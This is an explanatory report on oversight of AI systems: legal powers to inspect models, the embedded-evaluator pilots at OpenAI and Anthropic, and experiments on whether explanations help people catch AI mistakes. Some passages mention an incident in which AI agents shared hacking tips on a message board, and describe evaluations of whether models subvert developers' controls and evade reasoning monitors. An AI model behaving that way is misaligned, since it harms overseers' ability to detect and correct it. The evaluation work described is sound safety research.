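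The Product Liability Directive's rules on disclosure don't help here either, because they are for people suing over injury or damage.

An agency that has the software can get some of the missing information by rerunning the claimant's file itself. This is enough for the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested, provided the licence allows such tests and the agency still has the version that scored her. It isn't enough if the tribunal asks whether past investigators had mostly pursued people who moved often, because the vendor may be the only one who knows which cases it used for training.

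The agency can't pass the duty on to a vendor that refuses to answer that question. A claimant in the EU would complain about the agency, and the data protection authority could find that the agency had broken the law by using a model whose workings it couldn't explain. The vendor might lose a customer but would face no other consequences.

Public buyers can prevent this when they write the contract. Model clauses that the European Commission published in 2023 would require a supplier to help explain individual decisions by indicating the key factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. The clauses are voluntary, and an agency that signed a contract without such a clause would have to persuade the vendor to add one or stop using the score for decisions it must explain.

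## Who checks what AI companies know about their own models?

A vendor that built its product on another company's language model may be unable to explain its scores, even if it has agreed to, because the company that trained the model has the best evidence about it. Even at that company, the people who answer for the model may not have seen the evidence. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, the OpenAI leaders responsible for such incidents didn't realise how serious the agents' message board was.

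OpenAI's directors have a particular reason to want this kind of information. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. Directors who depend on management's reports could follow the requirement in good faith and still decide badly, because they can weigh only the risks they hear about.

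Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that develop them (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the company decided what to hand over.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must keep technical documentation. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.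 The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and it can do much more than read documents:

1. Under Article 91, it can ask for the provider's documentation, including test results, and for any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle the matter or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by deeper technical means, including the source code.
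3. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million.

Article 92 lets an outsider examine a closed model whether or not its owner agrees. How much the outsider learns will depend on how the Commission uses the article's phrase about technical means. The Commission's experts will often need the weights and the model's internal activity as well as the source code. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing engineers. The duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission has a weaker legal basis for examining a model that a company uses only internally.

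### What the states require

The United States has no federal equivalent, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's. Most of the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

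A developer of that size must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

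California officials learn about unreleased models only through what the company writes. The company may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The state gets no right to test a model or stop its release. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size.

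SB 53 requires a large developer to give employees who work on AI risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger. The developer must pass the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety engineer who found agents sharing hacking tips could therefore reach the directors without first convincing her manager.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same companies, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

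Mandatory audits raise the question of who may act as an auditor. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage, which would give them good reason to allow inspections but just as much reason to choose a lenient inspector.

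### From the White House accord to evaluators on site

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its promises without breaking the law. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. They would also monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

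Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The first step it proposes is to embed outside evaluators in the companies, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same "employee-like access" on 12 September.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, gives the best argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. It points out that outsiders used to test the last version of a model shortly before its release. This could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before any outsider tests it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and how staff respond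 to alerts, and nobody can learn either by questioning the model.

Employees can be as useful to an evaluator as data. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator who has only documents can ask about the message board only if a document mentions it.

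Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. By early December, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

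METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. In October, METR had proposed a much broader survey, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

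Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it had recommended that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims, and the pilot follows that design. The team will assess whether:

- training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls
- demanding tests can provoke such behaviour
- the models have attempted it during internal use
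- anyone monitoring their reasoning would notice

Apollo Research's team works on OpenAI's equipment and may discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to its agreement with OpenAI.

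Transluce is checking OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, under terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what they requested and what OpenAI refused.

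Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from it about the models that outsiders cannot otherwise test. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. This is much better for the directors than relying only on reports from the people they supervise.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

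| Who looks | At what | Who gets the findings | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, outputs and the model itself, including its source code | The Commission, as regulator | The model's sale in the EU |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The company's own risk summaries and incident reports | State officials; others only in summary | Nothing, though the attorney general can seek fines |
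| METR at OpenAI | One training run: saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI, and the public after redaction | Nothing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI, and the public after redaction | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, their chains of thought and OpenAI's tests of them | The board committee in full; the public in part | Nothing |
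| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Nothing |

### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx complained that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators, but notes that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap is serious because the problem in the Hugging Face case included staff dismissing an alert, as well as the models' behaviour.

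OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Those employees may not feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he and Mikita Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if he is right, a longer list of approved staff wouldn't help much.

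In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

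The dispute is hard to judge without one. But access to a single training run can't show whether other models attempted subversion while employees were using them, which is one of the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Since Apollo may publish its reasons, the public would learn something even from that report.

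### Secrets, money and a shortage of experts

The companies mainly object that evaluators could carry valuable secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* describes two precautions under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but the first would make evaluations less candid, because few employees will criticise their employer to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

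Publication is harder to settle, because the details of how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. On 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Within three days, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it only wants to redact confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix the problems they find before publication, which is sensible if a report describes a security hole that others could exploit.

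A company that redacts a public report can still give the full version to its directors, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's report, or to a regulator bound by confidentiality. The directors might prefer to keep bad news quiet, which a regulator would have less reason to do.

Evaluators also need money, and the companies have most of it. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two firms have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running the joint group. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered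 buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space. That removes one conflict of interest, but small nonprofits may struggle to pay for years of such work themselves. A law could require AI companies to pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditors, so that no company could reward a friendly one. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company in other ways. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual team members and chooses which of its staff they can talk to. Screening people for security risks is reasonable, but a company shouldn't be able to use it to exclude critics.

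The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the results are less reliable when researchers test groups of agents instead of one model. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the analyses by the investigators' AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once would stretch the few experts further and make it harder for anyone to compare the companies.

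Poor tests weaken outside testing, but they are also another reason to let evaluators see more than test results. Evaluators don't need a scientific breakthrough to read an alert, ask who received it and find out why the test continued.

### Who could stop a training run?

An embedded evaluator who thinks a training run should stop has to persuade the company to stop it. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would change this. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could then block a model it considered unsafe. The law would also require embedded evaluators and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days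 before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait. It has also postponed training its next major model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Critics in Congress think slowing down isn't enough, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

Under either kind of law, officials would need to know what a model can do before deciding whether to block it. If the only measurements came from the company that wanted to keep training it, officials would have to rely on those measurements, much as the company's directors do now.

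## Does seeing inside help people catch wrong decisions?

In the invented example, the benefits officer read the points sheet, phoned the claimant, learned about the hospital stay and corrected the score. That doesn't show whether real people would catch such a mistake. To find out, researchers give people advice from a system, make some of the advice wrong, and show only some of the people how the system works.

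### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants guessed the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up amounts for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw this sum, and others saw only the price it produced. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but both gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's guesses came from what they had seen.

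People who saw the model's two-feature sum were the best at predicting its prices, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms too high, and people who could see its workings moved away from that price less than people who couldn't. The gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small, and about a third in a second experiment that used typical American prices.

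The researchers suspected that the sum had overloaded people and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. Two further experiments support this. When people had to estimate every price before they were introduced to the model, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than before. When the screen flagged an apartment as unusual, the harm from seeing the workings nearly disappeared.

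This result counts against Rudin's expectation that a judge reading a points sheet would notice at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime. The sum here was about as readable as a model can be, and its error was just as obvious. The participants weren't property experts, though, and a benefits officer knows far more about late forms than most people know about Manhattan apartments.

### Clinicians and a biased model

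In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, more than 450 clinicians each read nine patient descriptions and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the nine cases came with a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

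The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted their low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
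| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the researchers concluded that the maps did little to help. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice when a model relied only on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. She told Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but the reader has to work out why. A written reason such as "aged over 80" might have been easier to question, but the experiment didn't include one.

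Heat maps also added little for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans in an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps could easily have been due to chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

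### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes

Suppose the agency's model makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the agency then adds explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers follow (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers reject (of 20) | 14 | 12 |
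| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 84 |

The officers make six more correct decisions, so the agency could fairly report that explanations improved accuracy. But the officers also catch two fewer of the model's mistakes. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers can't distinguish this result from better judgement. Some experiments can't detect the problem at all. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but tested only cases in which the advice was correct.

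*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either result.

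Whether the people were better at the task than the AI mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one set of experiments in which equally accurate AI systems helped people with different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who know a task well can tell when to overrule the AI. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't, and together with the AI they did worse than the AI alone. By this reasoning, an officer would likely be good at judging excuses for a late form and bad at judging whether an unusual pattern of bank transfers points to fraud.

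The same researchers now run a version of the review that AI agents update automatically. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 newer papers on generative AI, and in these, explanations do appear to be associated with larger improvements over people working alone. They call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The same pattern would also appear if explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive, as in the invented table. People working with AI still did worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

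### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so an officer may find their mistakes harder to notice than an odd sum. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients with food stamps and other benefits, work similar to the officer's. Without a chatbot, they answered 49% of a set of difficult questions correctly. Suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, the ones caseworkers without a chatbot were most likely to get right.

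These caseworkers often followed advice they knew enough to reject. That complicates the lesson from the birds, although the experiment didn't compare different explanations.

The best result for displayed reasoning comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. Those who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

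Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their other figures make this doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. When all three forms of advice were right, or all three were wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the chain of thought 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. These two figures come from at most five cases per group, and an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured the chain of thought. Even so, if the reasoning helped, it seems to have done so mostly by making good advice more convincing.

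In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how people judge wrong answers. They showed difficult science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates who knew the basics but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
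|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of it | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. The paper says that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but by these figures the chain of thought was more persuasive when the answer was right. It still didn't help people reject wrong answers. Only showing arguments on both sides came with a noticeable drop in wrong answers accepted, and with 25 people in each group, that six-point drop could be chance.

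*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) provides stronger evidence for showing both sides. People reporting illegal content online had to choose which law it broke. Some were given conventional explanations of the AI's advice. Others used "evaluative AI", a style of advice that generally sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose the correct law 28 percentage points more often than those given conventional explanations. Both groups found it much harder to correct a suggestion that was nearly right than one that was far off.

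Another experiment suggests why fluent reasoning does so little to help people catch wrong answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people trusted a model mainly when they agreed with its answer, even if its reasoning was flawed, and those who trusted it more found fewer of the flaws. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps without thinking. This is a serious weakness because a chain of thought often leaves out something that influenced the answer.

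Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that showing people a model's reasons can make their decisions more accurate but seldom makes them better at catching the model's mistakes. Giving them reasons to doubt its advice looks more promising.

### When checking becomes cheap

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers, which made their study a fair test of persuasion but a harsh test of whether explanations help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, and that people do so only when it takes little effort.

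In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In a difficult maze, checking a drawn route is much quicker than finding one. People accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made checking easier in this way, and also when the reward for being right was larger. The researchers infer that people who accept bad advice are often making a sensible choice about effort, and that many explanations fail because they don't save enough of it.

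The benefits officer faces the same choice. Let *q* be the chance that a score is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, and *c* the minutes the check takes. The time she spends for each mistake she finds is

*c* / (*q* × *d*)

Suppose one score in five is wrong. Reading the whole paper file takes her 40 minutes and reveals 80% of mistakes, so she spends an average of 40 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 250 minutes per mistake caught. If the screen shows the two moves and links to the entries, she can check them in two minutes. Even if she catches only half of the mistakes this way, she spends an average of 2 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 20 minutes per mistake caught.

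An officer who handles 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough for the short check but not the long one. But the check takes up her time for the claimant's benefit, and if her manager counts only finished files, even a two-minute check makes her look slow.

### Does answering for the result make people more careful?

In theory, accountability gives the officer a reason to spend those two minutes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Automation bias took the form of errors of omission, in which people missed a problem because the aid hadn't reported it, and errors of commission, in which they followed the aid even though more reliable instruments contradicted it.

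People made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, didn't have the same benefit. This matters in an office, where a manager can measure speed every day but may not learn about a wrong decision until the claimant wins an appeal.

The participants could also check other instruments. The sub-postmasters had far more at stake, but without the audit data they couldn't detect Horizon's errors however carefully they looked. Pressure to be accurate makes people look harder, which helps only if they have access to evidence of the errors.

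### When an explanation moves the blame

Explanations may also affect who takes the blame after a mistake. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations computed after a decision can draw responsibility away from the people who designed the system. Their argument has three steps:

1. People blame someone partly for the reasons behind what she did. A system that seems to give reasons looks like something that can deserve blame, so its designers get less.
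2. An explanation that tells someone what would have changed the result suggests that she had control over it. Other people, and perhaps she herself, may then hold her partly responsible.
3. Designers choose what the explanation includes, so they can encourage either mistake.

The agency's letter to the claimant is open to this objection. The sentence "If your form had been on time, the score would have been 40%" is true and helps her appeal. But it also sounds as if the decision was her fault, although the agency chose the threshold and the vendor built a model that counts a late form so heavily.

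Lima and colleagues say less about people like the officer, but they note that responsibility may shift from designers to users because users are close to the harmful decision, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Once the officer's screen shows reasons, the vendor can say that she saw them and signed anyway, even if she had 45 seconds and no power to override the score.

This argument is about what people are likely to think, and the evidence for it is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm whether or not the systems explained themselves. To confirm the argument, researchers would have to show that adding an explanation increases that blame or moves it to the claimant. A fair reply is that a person who can see a mistake and has the means to correct it does deserve more of the responsibility, so the transfer is unjust only when she lacks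 the means.

They recommend asking first whether a system needs explanations at all, preferring interpretable models because these keep attention on the designers' choices, and testing explanations on the people who will use or receive them. They also want binding regulation, since a company could offer explanations voluntarily to avoid being regulated. Interpretable models only partly solve the problem, because a points sheet would list the claimant's late form just as prominently as the letter does.

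### Should the law rely on a human overseer?

Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. The Act requires deployers to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. He also argued that because these policies create the expectation that somebody is watching, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and leave front-line officials to answer for the results.

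Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Under such a rule, the benefits agency would have to show how many wrong scores officers catch, not just write in its plans that "an officer reviews every score."

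One reply is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer can be effective if she has enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over her own conduct and the right intentions. The officer with 45 seconds doesn't meet the first two conditions, which is a reason to change her job before abolishing it. The bird experiment also shows that people can improve on an AI system when they know the subject well.

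Another reply is that a person can consider facts that aren't among the model's inputs. If the data have no column for hospital stays, the model can't take one into account, and more testing won't change that. Without the officer, the claimant would have nobody to tell about her hospital stay until her appeal.

Neither reply refutes Green's argument, because both depend on conditions the agency would have to prove it had met. But they suggest that the officer should instead check the facts behind the score and hear the claimant's excuse.

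### What would help the benefits officer?

The experiments point to changes in the order of her work as much as in what she sees:

1. She reads the file and records her own view before the score appears. People corrected the apartment model better after estimating first, and a caseworker who has written down an answer has something to compare with the chatbot's.
2. The screen then shows the score with a few facts that moved it and a link to the source of each. It also gives the strongest reason to doubt the score, and flags anything unusual about the file.
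3. She has time to check those facts, and can keep the payments going while she does.
4. Her manager judges her on whether her decisions turn out to be right, using a sample that someone else has investigated fully.

In the claimant's case, "two changes of address" would have explained the score and sounded like a reason for suspicion. If the screen had added that clerk 31 entered both moves on consecutive days, the officer would have had a reason to phone and a way to check the score.

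None of this would show the officer that past investigators had mostly pursued people who moved often, so the agency would still need an auditor to compare outcomes across many files.

The four steps are also partly guesswork, because researchers have tested the ideas behind them separately and mostly on people with little to lose. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone $2.50 however well they guessed. Palod and colleagues added 25 cents for each correct judgement. The clinicians and radiologists were experts, but no patient depended on their answers, and the caseworkers in the experiment answered test questions. Hardly any experiment includes people who could lose their jobs or would have to face someone they had harmed. Such people might check more carefully, or they might follow the system because doing so is easier to defend.

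Field trials are beginning, but they too can fail to measure whether people notice when a tool is wrong. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, where use tended to decline over time. Usage shows only whether staff like a tool enough to keep using it.

An agency could test whether explanations help by slipping invented files with known mistakes into its officers' queues, showing explanations with half of them, and counting how many mistakes the officers catch. No real claimant would lose money. If officers catch 30% of mistakes without explanations and 50% with them, about 90 invented files with explanations and 90 without would usually be enough to detect the difference.
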